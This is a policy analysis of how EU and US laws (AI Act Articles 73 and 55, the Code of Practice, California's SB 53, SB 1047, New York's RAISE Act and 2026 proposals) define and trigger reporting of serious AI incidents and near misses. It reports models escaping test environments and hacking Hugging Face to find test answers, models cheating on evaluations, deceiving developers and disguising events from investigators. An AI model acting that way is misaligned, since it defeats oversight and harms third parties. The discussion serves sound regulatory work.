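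A similar exception applies to providers of certain other high-risk systems if they are already covered by an equivalent reporting law. The Commission interprets this exception broadly. Its draft limits AI Act reports on systems in sectors such as electricity, gas and water to violations of fundamental rights, because EU laws on cybersecurity and the resilience of essential services already require reports from those sectors. One of its examples is software that decides which areas lose power during a shortage and systematically selects poor ones. The provider would report the discrimination under the AI Act, but not a disruption that destroyed the grid.

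That reading excludes nearly all the cases that the infrastructure category most obviously describes. It is also hard to reconcile with an earlier passage in the draft, where the Commission expects a provider to treat a disruption as a serious incident under the AI Act if a utility has reported it under the cybersecurity law, the provider's system caused it, and it is severe and irreversible. The exception in the AI Act depends on whether the *provider* is subject to an equivalent law. A power company usually is, but the firm that sold it the software may not be. The Commission will need to resolve this in the final guidance, because otherwise the vendor of a failed system might not have to report the incident to anyone.

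Article 73 does not cover some products. Under the Commission's draft, these include AI components of cars and aircraft, because those industries have their own safety rules. In principle, the EU can therefore have a complete record of deaths involving AI only if authorities combine reports from several reporting systems.

### Which duties apply now

Providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk are instead covered by Article 55(1)(c), which requires them to "keep track of, document and report" relevant information about serious incidents and possible corrective measures. This duty already applies, while Article 73 has almost nothing to apply to yet.

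The Digital Omnibus on AI delayed the high-risk rules but didn't change the date Article 73 starts to apply. It entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026), six days before the high-risk rules would have started to apply. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* says the delay covers sections 1 to 3 of the Act's Chapter III. Those sections include Article 6, which determines whether a system is high-risk, but not Article 73, which is in a different chapter.

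| Duty | Who has it | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Assess and reduce systemic risk, and report serious incidents (Article 55) | Providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk | Applies since 2 August 2025, and the Commission can enforce it since 2 August 2026. Models already on the market before August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 |
| Manage risks to health, safety and fundamental rights (Article 9) | Providers of high-risk systems | Starts on 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products |
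| Report serious incidents (Article 73) | Providers of high-risk systems | Formally in effect since 2 August 2026, but with no systems to cover until Article 6 applies |
| Assess the effect on fundamental rights before use (Article 27) | Some organisations that use high-risk systems | Starts on 2 December 2027 |

Other laws still apply in the meantime. A medical-device manufacturer must report a death its software caused, whether or not the AI Act treats the software as high-risk.

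### "Systems" and "models"

The one reporting duty that does apply, in Article 55, binds providers of *models*, but the article does not define a serious incident. The definition in Article 3(49) refers only to an incident or malfunctioning of an AI *system*. This is a problem because the Act distinguishes models from systems. A model is a component that becomes part of a system when somebody adds other components, such as a user interface. A chatbot, for example, is a system that contains a language model.

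A strict reading of Article 55 would require a report only if an AI system was involved. This restriction would have limited effect, because a model can hardly affect anyone until somebody connects it to other software. If a travel company's booking assistant gave a customer dangerous advice, the assistant would be a system, and nothing in Article 55 limits the duty to systems that the model's provider built. An AI agent with internet access during a company's internal test would probably count as a system too. The clearest gap is theft, because no AI system malfunctions when thieves copy a model's weights from a storage server.

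The alternative is to read "system" as "model" whenever Article 55 applies. The European Commission acknowledges in its draft that "serious incident" is defined only for systems. It refers model providers to the Code of Practice and to its guidelines on general-purpose models for how the term applies to them. It also concedes that these guidelines don't bind providers and that only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the law authoritatively. The broader reading is still more likely to prevail, because the Court often interprets laws in light of their purpose, and the legislators clearly wanted model providers to report incidents involving their models.

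The reporting duty may not cover unreleased models, because the Act's definition of a general-purpose model leaves out models "used for research, development or prototyping activities before they are placed on the market". If such a model escapes from a test and breaks into another company's computers, its developer could argue that the duty never applied. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) identifies this as an open question in the Commission's inquiries into OpenAI and Anthropic. The argument is weaker if the escaped model is a version of one already on sale.

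SB 53 doesn't have this gap, because it applies from the moment training begins. The EU fills it mainly through the Code of Practice. Signatories commit to reporting serious incidents "along the entire model lifecycle", which would include the period before release.

### What the Code of Practice adds

The Code also sets a reporting deadline for serious cybersecurity breaches, a category that does not appear in the Act's definition of a serious incident in Article 3(49). The category expressly includes the copying out of a model's weights, whether by a thief or by the model itself, even if nobody is hurt. A signatory whose weights were stolen would therefore have to tell the EU's AI Office, even if SB 53 required no report to California.

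A signatory might argue that the Code's deadline for breaches applies only to those that are already serious incidents under the Act. On that reading, the deadline would add little, because a breach that caused a death or wrecked a power station would already have a deadline under another heading. A more serious problem is that the Code is voluntary. Providers can demonstrate compliance in other ways (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Overview of the Code of Practice*, 2025). A company that hadn't signed could argue that stolen weights are not a serious incident, since it still has the originals and its property is arguably unharmed.

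As part of risk planning, the Code also requires signatories to protect their models against unauthorised access and theft. A model is exempt if it is less capable than one whose parameters the public can already download. Stealing an exempt model would give a criminal little beyond what is already available for free.

Hennis (2026), in *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed*, points out that the Act never mentions near misses, but three measures in the Code do. Signatories use information about near misses to identify systemic risks. A near miss can also require them to reassess their whole safety framework or update the model report they gave the AI Office, but they don't have to file an incident report about it. The AI Office may therefore learn of a near miss from a revised risk assessment, some time after the event.

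Digital Policy Alert notes that the Commission's reporting template for model providers follows the Code. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025), signatories' reports must include a timeline, the harm and the people affected, the chain of events, the model's involvement, corrective actions, and a root cause analysis. Under the Code, reporting an incident is not an admission of wrongdoing. This matters most in borderline cases, where a company might otherwise stay silent to avoid appearing guilty.

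### A definition from product-safety law

The EU's incident definition makes more sense as product-safety law. The EU's 2017 Medical Device Regulation also uses the term "serious incident" and the phrase "directly or indirectly". Its definition covers the death of a patient, user or other person, a serious deterioration in someone's health, and a serious threat to public health. The reporting deadline is generally 15 days, but 10 for a death and two for a public health threat. Article 73 of the AI Act has the same three periods, but the shortest applies to disruptions of critical infrastructure and to widespread infringements, which harm people's collective interests in several EU countries. The European Commission acknowledges that guidance on medical devices inspired its list of serious health harms.

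Product regulators care about a single injury because products of the same type tend to share defects. If one insulin pump delivers a fatal dose, the fault may be in 20,000 other pumps, and the regulator can order a recall before a second patient dies. This reasoning applies well to software, since every copy of a program contains the same bug. Under Article 73, a national authority has seven days from receiving a report to take appropriate measures.

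The term "systemic risk" came into the Act later than "serious incident", and for a different reason. When the Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, it mainly covered AI in particular products and uses. Legislators added rules for the most capable general-purpose models during negotiations, after such models had become widely popular. They worried that this technology could affect a whole society through thousands of products at once, which no list of individual uses would capture. For incident reports about these models, they reused the term "serious incident" from the draft law.

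This history explains why the EU's two definitions diverge only for general-purpose models. Providers of high-risk systems will have to plan for risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, and report serious harm of mostly the same kinds. Wrongly rejecting one patient can count both as a risk to plan for and as an incident to report. A provider of a general-purpose model plans for harm to society at large but reports using a definition that legislators designed for products such as pumps and lifts. If its chatbot's mistaken medical advice killed one person, the death could well be a serious incident, even though the harm would be far too small in scale to count as a systemic risk. California normally wouldn't require the provider to report the same death.

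The legislators copied only part of the medical-device definition. That definition also covers an incident that "might have led or might lead" to death or serious harm, so a manufacturer has to report a faulty pump even if a nurse switches it off in time. The Commission's 2021 proposal for the AI Act contained almost the same words, but the final Act covers only an incident that "leads to" harm. A provider whose system nearly kills a patient therefore has no duty under the Act to report it.

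## The case for reporting only grave events

Supporters of a narrow reporting trigger think it would be a mistake to require developers to report every event that points to a severe danger, even though doing so could narrow the gap between a law's two definitions. California's Office of Emergency Services, which had found that the Hugging Face intrusion fell below the reporting threshold, told Mission Local that the state's law isn't meant to require a report each time an AI company is involved in a cybersecurity incident.

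### Planning can be speculative, but reporting needs facts

The main argument is that risk planning and incident reporting have different purposes. A developer planning ahead should consider dangers that will probably never arise. Its staff might spend a month studying whether a model could help someone make a nerve agent and conclude that it couldn't. If they are wrong, the company hasn't necessarily broken the law, because SB 53's ban on false statements about catastrophic risk exempts reasonable statements made in good faith.

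A duty to report leaves less room for error. A large developer must report an incident within 15 days of discovering it, and faces a penalty of up to $1 million if it fails to. An engineer who notices something odd in a log therefore needs to know whether the 15 days have begun. It is fairly easy to tell whether somebody has died, but much harder to tell whether an event could have become a catastrophe in slightly different circumstances, and two careful engineers might disagree.

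Experience with cybersecurity law gives this argument some support. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) compares the phrase "critical safety incident" with the wording of a 2022 federal law on cyberattacks against critical infrastructure. Four years after Congress passed that law, the incidents that companies must report still have no settled definition.

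However, the argument supports clear triggers, which aren't always narrow. SB 53's deception category is narrow but unclear. It requires the developer to judge whether an episode shows "materially increased catastrophic risk", which is the kind of speculation that supporters want to keep out of reporting.

The technology industry asked legislators to unify the bill's terms and criteria as much as possible, not to adopt two different definitions. In a July 2025 letter reproduced by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025), the California Chamber of Commerce and other trade groups called the bill's definitions "vague and contradictory". They also wanted a narrower planning duty focused on dangers that only advanced models create, so they would have rejected the idea that planning can safely be broad.

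### Cost, overload and security

A small office can examine a few reports closely. SB 53 requires the Office of Emergency Services to review every report from a developer, though it doesn't have to review reports from the public. Suppose five developers each reported 20 suspicious AI agent actions a day. The Office would have to review 36,500 reports a year, and a report of a grave event might wait months for review.

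The Reason Foundation, a free-market think tank, warns in *California’s AI law works by staying narrow* that paperwork under SB 53 could become "bureaucratic sludge" that hides real risks. The warning is about risk planning, specifically the summaries of internal risk assessments that large developers file every quarter even if nothing has changed. The same worry could apply to incident reports, but the foundation counts incident reporting among the law's strengths. It also hopes the law's disclosures will reveal patterns in how models behave, but a handful of incident reports would reveal little about those patterns.

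Companies also worry about the burden of reporting. In a later letter, reproduced in the Assembly committee's September analysis, three trade groups objected that a developer may not know all the facts within 15 days. They called $1 million an excessive fine for what might be a paperwork error, and asked for at least 60 days to correct violations. A wider trigger would create more opportunities for such errors. But SB 53 lets a developer amend its report later, and on the form the developer has to give only the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short description, and whether the model was in internal use. The maximum fine for one violation is less than 0.2% of the annual revenue of any company subject to it. Most of the work created by a wide reporting duty would probably be sorting through events to decide which ones qualify.

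Reports can also expose weaknesses. The trade groups warned that criminals and foreign adversaries might try to steal the risk summaries the Office holds. The R Street Institute's *California regulation frenzy risks burgeoning AI industry* raises a similar concern about the transparency reports developers must publish. An incident report could be just as sensitive if it explained how a model escaped from a test, although the form's "short and plain statement" doesn't require that much detail.

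A wide duty might even discourage developers from looking for problems, because a company that had to report every alarming result could report fewer by testing less. Legislators can avoid much of this problem by exempting tests. The July draft of SB 53 had a much wider deception category than the final law, but it already excluded evaluations designed to make a model deceive its developer.

### Starting narrow and relying on other laws

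Some supporters see a narrow law as a first step. In *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a report for the American Enterprise Institute, John Bailey calls mandatory transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can. His argument favours disclosure over technical requirements, but it does not settle how many incidents a company should disclose. Tara Gallegos, a spokesperson for Governor Newsom, similarly defended SB 53, telling Mission Local that the state designed the law to be updated as threats evolve.

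A narrow trigger produces little of the evidence legislators need to decide whether to widen it, and SB 53's annual review doesn't cover the incident categories.

Supporters can also point to laws that already cover ordinary harms. In a short post, *AI regulation*, the technology consultant Neely (2026) argues that computer-misuse law, negligence and existing disclosure duties apply to AI agents without amendment. On similar reasoning, the EU's AI Act leaves deaths involving medical devices to the medical-device rules.

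These laws don't necessarily give an AI regulator the information it needs. Computer-misuse law can punish a hacker without requiring anyone to tell the state which model carried out the attack. Data-breach laws mostly require notice from the business whose data was stolen, which may not know that an AI agent was responsible.

A federal system might eventually fill this gap. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes how a White House task force, the Super Intelligence Force, said in October 2026 that developers must immediately disclose incidents involving their models. The task force then put a senior defence official in charge of designing the process. If the process works, California could leave smaller incidents to federal officials, but it would depend on them to pass on what they learned.

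### How SB 53's definitions changed in 2025

The drafting history shows how much of the mismatch legislators intended. The Assembly committee analysed the bill in July 2025 and again in September, when its definitions were final.

| Provision | July 2025 | Final law | Committee's explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths and serious injuries in the planning threshold | More than 100, which the July amendments cut to 50 | More than 50 | None |
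| Events that count together | "Single incident, scheme, or course of conduct" | "Single incident" | None specific to this change |
| Theft of model weights | Always reportable | Reportable if it causes death or bodily injury | Opponents' concerns |
| Loss of control | Reportable if it causes death, bodily injury or financial or property damage | Reportable if it causes death or bodily injury | None specific to this change |
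| Deceiving the developer to get around controls | Reportable outside tests for deception | Must also show materially increased catastrophic risk | None specific to this change |
| A model first reaching a danger threshold in the developer's plan | Reportable under the July amendments | Not reportable | None |
| Who receives reports | Attorney General | Office of Emergency Services | None |

The July draft also defined severe harm differently for planning and reporting, but in that draft the difference made reporting broader. Developers would have had to tell the Attorney General about stolen weights and deceptive models even if no one had been hurt yet. The amendment on danger thresholds would have linked the two duties directly by requiring a report when a model reached a level of danger identified in the developer's own plan.

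The final law reversed much of this. In September, the committee listed the new harm requirements among several changes made to address opponents' concerns. Winshell (2025), in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line*, also reports that legislators weakened the bill after lobbying by the technology industry. The committee's explanation fits the change to the category for theft of weights, which previously required no harm, but it doesn't explain why property damage disappeared from the loss-of-control category, which had always required some harm.

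By contrast, lowering the casualty threshold from 100 to 50 expanded the planning duty. It also slightly expanded reporting, because the catastrophic-harm category depends on the definition of catastrophic risk. The committee discussed many of the July amendments at length but gave no reason for this one. Nothing in either analysis suggests that legislators chose 50 with the reporting trigger in mind.

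The trade groups had objected to the words "scheme, or course of conduct", which don't appear in the final law. Removing those words gives a developer a better argument that a long series of small thefts doesn't count as one incident.

The reasons for changing who receives the reports are less clear. Under the July draft, companies would have reported to the Attorney General, the only official who could sue them for violations. The committee also doubted that the Attorney General could respond quickly to an emergency. In September it repeated this doubt almost word for word about the new recipient, the Office of Emergency Services, even though a disaster-response agency seems better suited to receiving news of grave events.

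Other passages also look like leftovers from the July draft. The committee's example of an urgent report, a model that "helped develop a bioweapon", made more sense under that draft, when reaching a danger threshold could have been reportable even if nobody had released the weapon. After legislators dropped that trigger, the committee kept both the example and its statement that reporting should catch harms "before escalating into catastrophes". Both passages are therefore weaker evidence for a broad reading of the final law than they first appear. The wider incident definition in California's Labor Code may also be a leftover, since it still refers to foundation models and property damage, as the July draft did.

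The harm requirement for stolen weights was thus a deliberate concession, while several other differences look accidental or have no recorded explanation. A political compromise can still be good policy, but there is little sign in the drafting history that legislators worked out how the two definitions should relate.

### Would the state learn anything new?

The weakest point in the case for a narrow trigger is that the state may already know about most events grave enough to report. If a gas attack kills 60 people, the Office of Emergency Services will hear about it long before the developer's 15-day reporting deadline.

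A report could still reveal the model's role. The police might find the chemicals without realising that a chatbot had corrected the recipe. The developer could search its records and perhaps identify other users asking the same questions. This would be valuable, especially in the first few days. But the police might find the conversations on the attacker's laptop without a report. SB 53's deadline also starts only when the developer discovers the incident, so a developer that never searches its records may have nothing to report.

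Supporters could reply that news of less deadly events tends to come out anyway. *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, from the research organisation GovAI, notes that the public learned of recent incidents from independent researchers, AI companies, the companies that rogue agents had breached, and government evaluators. GovAI treats this as evidence of gaps in the reporting rules, which seems the better interpretation. Fischer and Presta (2026) point out in *AI Goes Off Script* that companies currently decide how, when and what to report. In May 2026, autonomous agents hijacked a German website, but the incident became public only months later, when Reuters linked it to OpenAI.

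A reporting trigger can be narrow without requiring an injury. The theft of a frontier model's weights, for example, should be rare enough not to overwhelm a small office with reports, and a company that discovers one can report it without speculating about what else might have happened. The state is also unlikely to learn of the theft otherwise, because neither the thieves nor the company has much reason to announce it. Concerns about workload and clarity therefore don't justify waiting for an injury. Secrecy is a better objection, since a leaked report would show other attackers that the company's defences had failed, but the company could report the theft without explaining how the thieves got in.

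## The case for reporting near misses and smaller harms

Critics of California's narrow reporting trigger want to widen it in two ways. Some want developers to report dangerous events before anyone is hurt. Others want them to report harm that has already happened but is far from catastrophic, such as one person's death or a biased hiring decision. A law could make either change without the other. If thieves copied a model's weights but hadn't yet used them, a rule about dangerous events would require a report and a rule about smaller harms would not. The reverse would be true if a chatbot's mistaken medical advice killed a patient.

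### Reporting before anyone knows how serious an event is

Deception is the only category in which SB 53 requires reports before harm occurs. A developer has to report only if a model deceived it in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk. Arnold and Llerena, of the Institute for Law & AI, argue that this is backwards, because in many cases nobody can tell whether the threshold is met without the information that incident reporting is meant to produce.

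Their questions about the Hugging Face intrusion show what an outsider would want to know to judge how worrying it was: how well OpenAI had secured the test environment, whether the prompts pushed the models hard to succeed, which usual safeguards were off, and how hard the models were to stop. A model getting through a badly configured barrier under heavy pressure to finish a task is weaker evidence of future danger than a model defeating a strong barrier without such pressure. These facts would help to settle whether the event showed increased risk, but under SB 53 the state can be sure of getting a report only after the developer has decided that it did.

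The developer has the logs and could answer many of these questions itself, but it may not investigate quickly or judge its own conduct fairly. A company in doubt also has reasons to stay silent. Hoefer points out that a candid report records what failed and what engineers knew at the time, which could help a plaintiff or prosecutor as much as a safety researcher. Companies may also wait for certainty. Fischer and Presta note that OpenAI apologised for waiting until it had finished an internal investigation before sharing preliminary findings about a different breach with the Australian government. A reporting trigger that depends on the results of an investigation gives companies a legal reason to wait.

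Near misses can also provide evidence much sooner than disasters, because there are more of them. Suppose an AI agent can cause a catastrophe only if three safeguards all fail, and each fails independently in one task out of 100. If the agent performs 100,000 tasks a year, all three will fail together about once a decade, but exactly two will fail about 30 times a year. An authority that received reports only of catastrophes might wait ten years for the first one, without hearing about the roughly 300 near misses in that time. In practice, safeguards aren't fully independent, since one software bug may disable two of them, but near-miss reports are a good way to discover such shared weaknesses.

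Hoefer adds that a collection of reports could show which alarming events rarely progress towards harm. A regulator could then stop asking about those events, which might benefit companies. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) describes SB 53 as a way to generate evidence about AI risks for future policy, and a law with that aim has good reason to collect near misses.

### Reporting what would change people's understanding of risk

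Arnold and Llerena would base reporting on how likely information is to change the government's or the public's understanding of risk. They suggest covering events that are unexpected, that indicate advanced capabilities in areas such as biology and hacking, or that reveal failures of safety or security. Any event involving deception or loss of control would require a report, but other events could qualify too. The theft of a model would count even if nobody was hurt.

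Covering near misses and smaller harms would produce more reports, so Arnold and Llerena want each report to take less work. For many events, companies could have more time to report, or could send a simple notice first and a full account after dealing with the problem. The law could also let them combine and anonymise some reports. Arnold and Llerena would keep the narrow categories in today's laws for more burdensome disclosures, and require rapid reporting only for a small number of the most severe incidents.

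They also want an agency to be able to revise the list of reportable events by regulation, because some events become less informative once people understand them. Investigators might learn a great deal from the first escape through a particular kind of software flaw but very little from the fiftieth. But a fiftieth escape would suggest that developers had failed to fix a known problem, so a regulator might still want to count such events even if it no longer needed a description of each one.

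"Unexpected" is probably the hardest term in the proposal to apply consistently. Suppose agents at two companies use stolen passwords to leave their test environments. One company had predicted this in its risk assessment, and the other had considered it very unlikely. If the term means unexpected by the developer, only the second company has to report. A developer could then avoid reporting by listing every conceivable misbehaviour in its risk assessment. If it means unexpected by the public, both companies may have to report, but each has to guess what the public already knows.

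A regulator could instead compare the event with what the developer has already published or told the state. Developers would report any dangerous behaviour unless those documents already described it as having happened, even if they had predicted it. Two engineers would be more likely to agree on what a document contains than on what is publicly known. They might still disagree about which behaviour is dangerous, so the regulator would need to list examples.

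### Risk-based triggers in earlier bills

California and New York legislators had already written broader triggers. Senator Scott Wiener's first AI safety bill, SB 1047, covered any incident that demonstrably increased the risk of a "critical harm" in one of four ways. The California Legislature passed the bill in 2024, but Governor Newsom vetoed it. The four ways were:

- a model acting autonomously, other than at a user's request;
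- the theft, escape or accidental release of a model's weights, or unauthorised access to them;
- a critical failure of technical or administrative controls;
- unauthorised use of a model to cause or enable a critical harm.

Critical harms included mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage from certain kinds of event, but an incident didn't have to cause any harm to be reportable. Developers would have had 72 hours to tell the Attorney General.

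New York's RAISE Act, as legislators first passed it in June 2025, had almost the same list of incidents as SB 1047 and the same 72-hour reporting deadline. It defined a critical harm as at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1 billion in damage, from listed causes. An incident counted if it provided demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of such a harm, whereas under SB 1047 the incident itself had to increase the risk. If a model escaped from a test and engineers deleted it an hour later, the escape might not have made a catastrophe more likely, but it would be evidence that the risk had been higher than people thought. New York's original wording handled this case better, but legislators replaced it with California's four categories in the 2026 amendment.

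Both bills used the same idea of severe harm for planning and reporting. Developers had to prevent critical harms and report events that made those harms more likely, or seem more likely, so the state did not have to wait for a catastrophe to learn of the danger.

Wiener told Mission Local that he believes SB 1047 would have covered the Hugging Face intrusion, since the bill had several triggers. The intrusion seems to fit two of them, because the models did something no user had requested and OpenAI's containment failed. But the bill also required that an incident demonstrably increase the risk of mass casualties or $500 million in damage, and it is less clear that the intrusion did. SB 1047 didn't require proof of deception or a "material" increase in risk, as SB 53's deception category does, but a company reluctant to report could still have argued that the intrusion fell short.

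### Would two companies report the same near misses?

A duty to report near misses needs a definition that different companies will apply in roughly the same way. The US government published one in October 2026 in *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training*, voluntary guidance from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). The guidance first defines a "control incident", in which AI agents take "significant uninstructed actions" that compromise the limits an operator has set on their task or the measures that ensure human oversight. An action is uninstructed if neither the operator nor an attacker directed the agent to take it. The guidance then defines a near miss as an event that didn't become a control incident but created a "reasonably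 foreseeable or imminent risk" of one.

The federal near miss is therefore an event that nearly became a loss of control, whether or not it came close to a catastrophe. A control incident that hurt nobody could be a near miss in the OECD's sense, because it might have caused harm. The federal definition is easier to apply than a rule about near-catastrophes, because engineers can often work out whether an agent almost left its test environment but would have much more trouble determining whether it almost killed 50 people.

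Companies could still disagree about what counts as a near miss. Suppose agents at two companies try to connect to an outside server without permission, and a firewall blocks both. One company records a near miss because a single wrong setting would have let the agent connect. The other decides its firewall worked as intended and records nothing. Both decisions are reasonable under the federal wording, which doesn't specify how many more things would have had to go wrong. The word "significant" also leaves room for judgement. The agencies ask each organisation to set its own severity criteria and leave common severity scores to future work.

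The number of reports could depend heavily on these choices. Arnold and Llerena cite a finding by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, that models "routinely attempted to cheat" on its hardest tasks. If every attempt to get around a restriction counted as a near miss, a large developer might have thousands to report.

A regulator could define near misses by facts that engineers can observe. For example, it could require a report whenever an agent gets past at least one security control without being instructed to and no more than one other control stands between it and the public internet. Under this rule, both companies in the firewall example would have to report if their agents had already broken out of a sealed test environment and only the firewall had stopped them, but not if the firewall was the first control the agents met. Companies might still count controls differently,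 since two settings on one firewall could be one control or two, but a regulator could check what they disagreed about.

Even under a precise rule, a company that watches its agents closely will file different reports from one that doesn't. GovAI therefore recommends specifying which data developers must preserve and extending mandatory reporting to near misses and to incidents during training, evaluation and internal use. It also proposes piloting "safe harbour" arrangements to encourage candid, early reports, which could address the legal risk that Hoefer describes. *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* (Matias and Zhang, 2026) adds that training can give models an incentive to mislead testers and incident investigators. If so, a company could search its records honestly and still miss an event because the model had disguised it.

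### The argument for counting ordinary harm

CalMatters reports that other critics object to SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk because it doesn't include AI's effects on the environment, the spread of disinformation, or the way AI can perpetuate sexism and racism. The law also doesn't apply to systems that governments use to profile or score people, which can lead to false accusations of fraud or the loss of public services.

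These critics have a strong point that people are already suffering serious harms, such as losing a job or a benefit because of faulty software, that fall far below California's threshold of 50 casualties. One death may also point to a defect that threatens many other users, as it can with a faulty insulin pump.

Dixon and Frase (2024) made a related case in *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting*, before SB 53 existed. They warned that AI incidents were becoming more frequent while the United States had no concerted effort to document them. They proposed combining mandatory, voluntary and citizen reporting.

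Matias and Zhang argue that laws should also look beyond the largest models. They think a model's autonomy, the tools it can use and the setting it operates in are better criteria for risk than the amount of computing used to train it. They cite University of Toronto researchers who showed in June 2026 that publicly available models, running on local machines, could power a computer worm that adapts as it spreads. The developer of a downloadable model may never learn how people use it, so Matias and Zhang want reporting to extend to the companies that build and run products with it. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* also calls for companies that host and deploy models to have duties, but the duty it describes is to secure their systems.

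Defenders of SB 53 can reply that these harms need different regulators. A civil rights agency understands hiring discrimination better than a disaster-response agency does, and can order an employer to remedy it. The Governor of California says the state already has laws on nearly every major area of AI policy, including companion chatbots, privacy, deepfakes, fraud, workers and the government's own use of AI. *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026) also refers to an earlier order on protecting civil rights when the state buys and adopts AI. On this view, adding every other harm to SB 53's specialised job would make the Office of Emergency Services worse at it.

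This is a good argument for sending the reports somewhere else, but it doesn't show that another agency will receive them. A law that prohibits discrimination doesn't necessarily require a company to report its own biased software. The EU has partly separated the question of which harms companies must report from the question of who receives the reports. Its definition of a serious incident covers many ordinary harms, but reports on high-risk systems mostly go to national product regulators.

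A rule about ordinary harm would also have to work consistently across companies. Even when the harm is a death, it is difficult to connect it to AI. If 500 million people use a chatbot and four in every 1,000 die each year from all causes, about 5,500 users would die every day, nearly all for reasons unrelated to the chatbot. A company that searched the dead users' conversations for bad advice would find more reportable deaths than a company that waited for a lawsuit.

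The rule could instead require a report when a company receives a credible allegation, such as a coroner's finding or a family's complaint with supporting messages. Two companies would probably agree on whether they had received such a document. The authority would miss deaths that nobody had connected with AI, but it would no longer depend on each company's view of what caused a death.

Discrimination is harder to detect in a single case, because a rejected applicant rarely knows how the software treated everyone else, and it often shows up only in statistics. American employment regulators have long used a rule of thumb that a group's selection rate is suspicious if it is less than four-fifths of the highest group's rate. If a hiring tool accepts 50% of men and 35% of women, the women's rate is 70% of the men's, so a reporting rule built on this test would require a report. Two employers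 with the same figures would reach the same answer, but an employer that never collected the figures would have nothing to report, so the rule would need to require testing too. It would also have to apply to the employer or the seller of the hiring tool, since the developer of the underlying model seldom sees who gets the job.

### The reform proposals of 2026

Four proposals in 2026 would widen incident reporting. In June, Representative Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the AI Incident Reporting Act in Congress (PYMNTS, *House Republican Introduces Bill Requiring AI Firms to Report Serious Safety Incidents*, 2026). In August, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, which it supported only after Newsom signed it (The Next Web, *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*).

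California's government then published its own recommendations in November, in *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*. Governor-elect Xavier Becerra pledged to move quickly on legislation after taking office in January, according to Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026). The latest proposal is a bill from Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, summarised in her office's *The AI Safety Standards, Uniform Review, and Enforcement (ASSURE) Act* (2026).

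| Proposal | What developers would report | Deadline | Progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Incident Reporting Act | Attempts by a model to evade oversight, bypass safeguards or undermine its operator's control; unauthorised access to weights; incidents involving possible chemical, biological, nuclear, cyber or other threats to public safety | Seven days after discovery, to the Department of Commerce, which would tell Congress about the most serious threats within 48 hours | Introduced in June 2026; not law |
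| OpenAI's request | Conduct that "could bypass a third party's security controls" and compromise its confidential information, including during training and evaluation | No new deadline announced | SB 53's incident definition remains unchanged |
| *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond* | A wider range of safety incidents, with no exact trigger in the Governor's summary | None in the summary | Recommendation only |
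| ASSURE Act (AB 1) | Critical safety incidents, including loss-of-control events like those of summer 2026 | 24 hours, or one hour if lives are at imminent risk | Introduced in December 2026 |

Moran's bill is the clearest example of requiring reports before harm occurs. A developer would have to disclose unauthorised access to its model weights even if no one had been injured, and a model's attempt to escape oversight could count even if it failed. Companies would probably apply the rule on weights consistently, but the rule on attempts would need a minimum level of seriousness because models often try to get around restrictions during tests.

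Congress has also considered a reporting duty in a broader discussion draft, the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. PYMNTS reports that Moran expects a separate bill to have a better chance. If Congress doesn't pass his bill before the current term ends in early January 2027, supporters will have to introduce it again. If it did pass, developers might not have to report everything twice, because the California Legislature let the Office of Emergency Services recognise federal reporting rules that are substantially equivalent to SB 53's or stricter.

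OpenAI's trigger is much narrower. It would cover an intrusion into another company's confidential files, but probably not a model disabling its developer's monitoring or the theft of its weights. The word "could" is also ambiguous. One developer might report every failed attempt to log in to another company's system, while another might report only conduct that had a realistic chance of success.

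The larger change in OpenAI's request is that developers would have to monitor models during training and evaluation, since they can't report an event they never notice. This could be expensive. In *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026), Darren Kimura, who runs an AI control company, warns that the cost could create a "moat" protecting OpenAI from smaller competitors if the rules eventually applied to them too. He also accepts that the protections may be necessary. Legislators could limit the problem by using SB 53's revenue threshold to require monitoring only from large developers, while still asking smaller ones to report what they find.

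The ASSURE Act would shorten deadlines sharply, whereas Arnold and Llerena would relax them for many events. A day is enough time to report that somebody has copied a model's weights or that an agent has entered another company's network, but it is little time to decide whether an agent's behaviour shows increased catastrophic risk. The bill's deadlines will therefore work only if it defines loss of control by facts a developer can establish on the first day and lets the developer explain their significance later.

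## Whether the definitions caught the AI incidents of 2026

Critics of harm-based triggers argue that such triggers miss the events that matter most for catastrophic risk, because a model can behave dangerously without injuring anyone. Until the summer of 2026, critics and defenders had to rely largely on hypothetical cases. The intrusion into Hugging Face in July was the first major real case, and OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta have since disclosed others.

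### The intrusion into Hugging Face

OpenAI was running an internal test of how well its models could hack. It tested GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already on sale, and a more capable unreleased model. For the test, it had turned off the filters that its public products use to block hacking. The models left the closed test environment and broke into Hugging Face to look for the answers to the test, though no human had told them to do either.

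The California State Assembly's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Cybersecurity* (2026), a background paper for a hearing on 10 August, cites a count of 17,600 hacking actions between 9 and 13 July. The models also got into accounts on several other online services. Mission Local reports that about 700 of the agents, each a running copy of one of the models, joined the attack on Hugging Face's servers.

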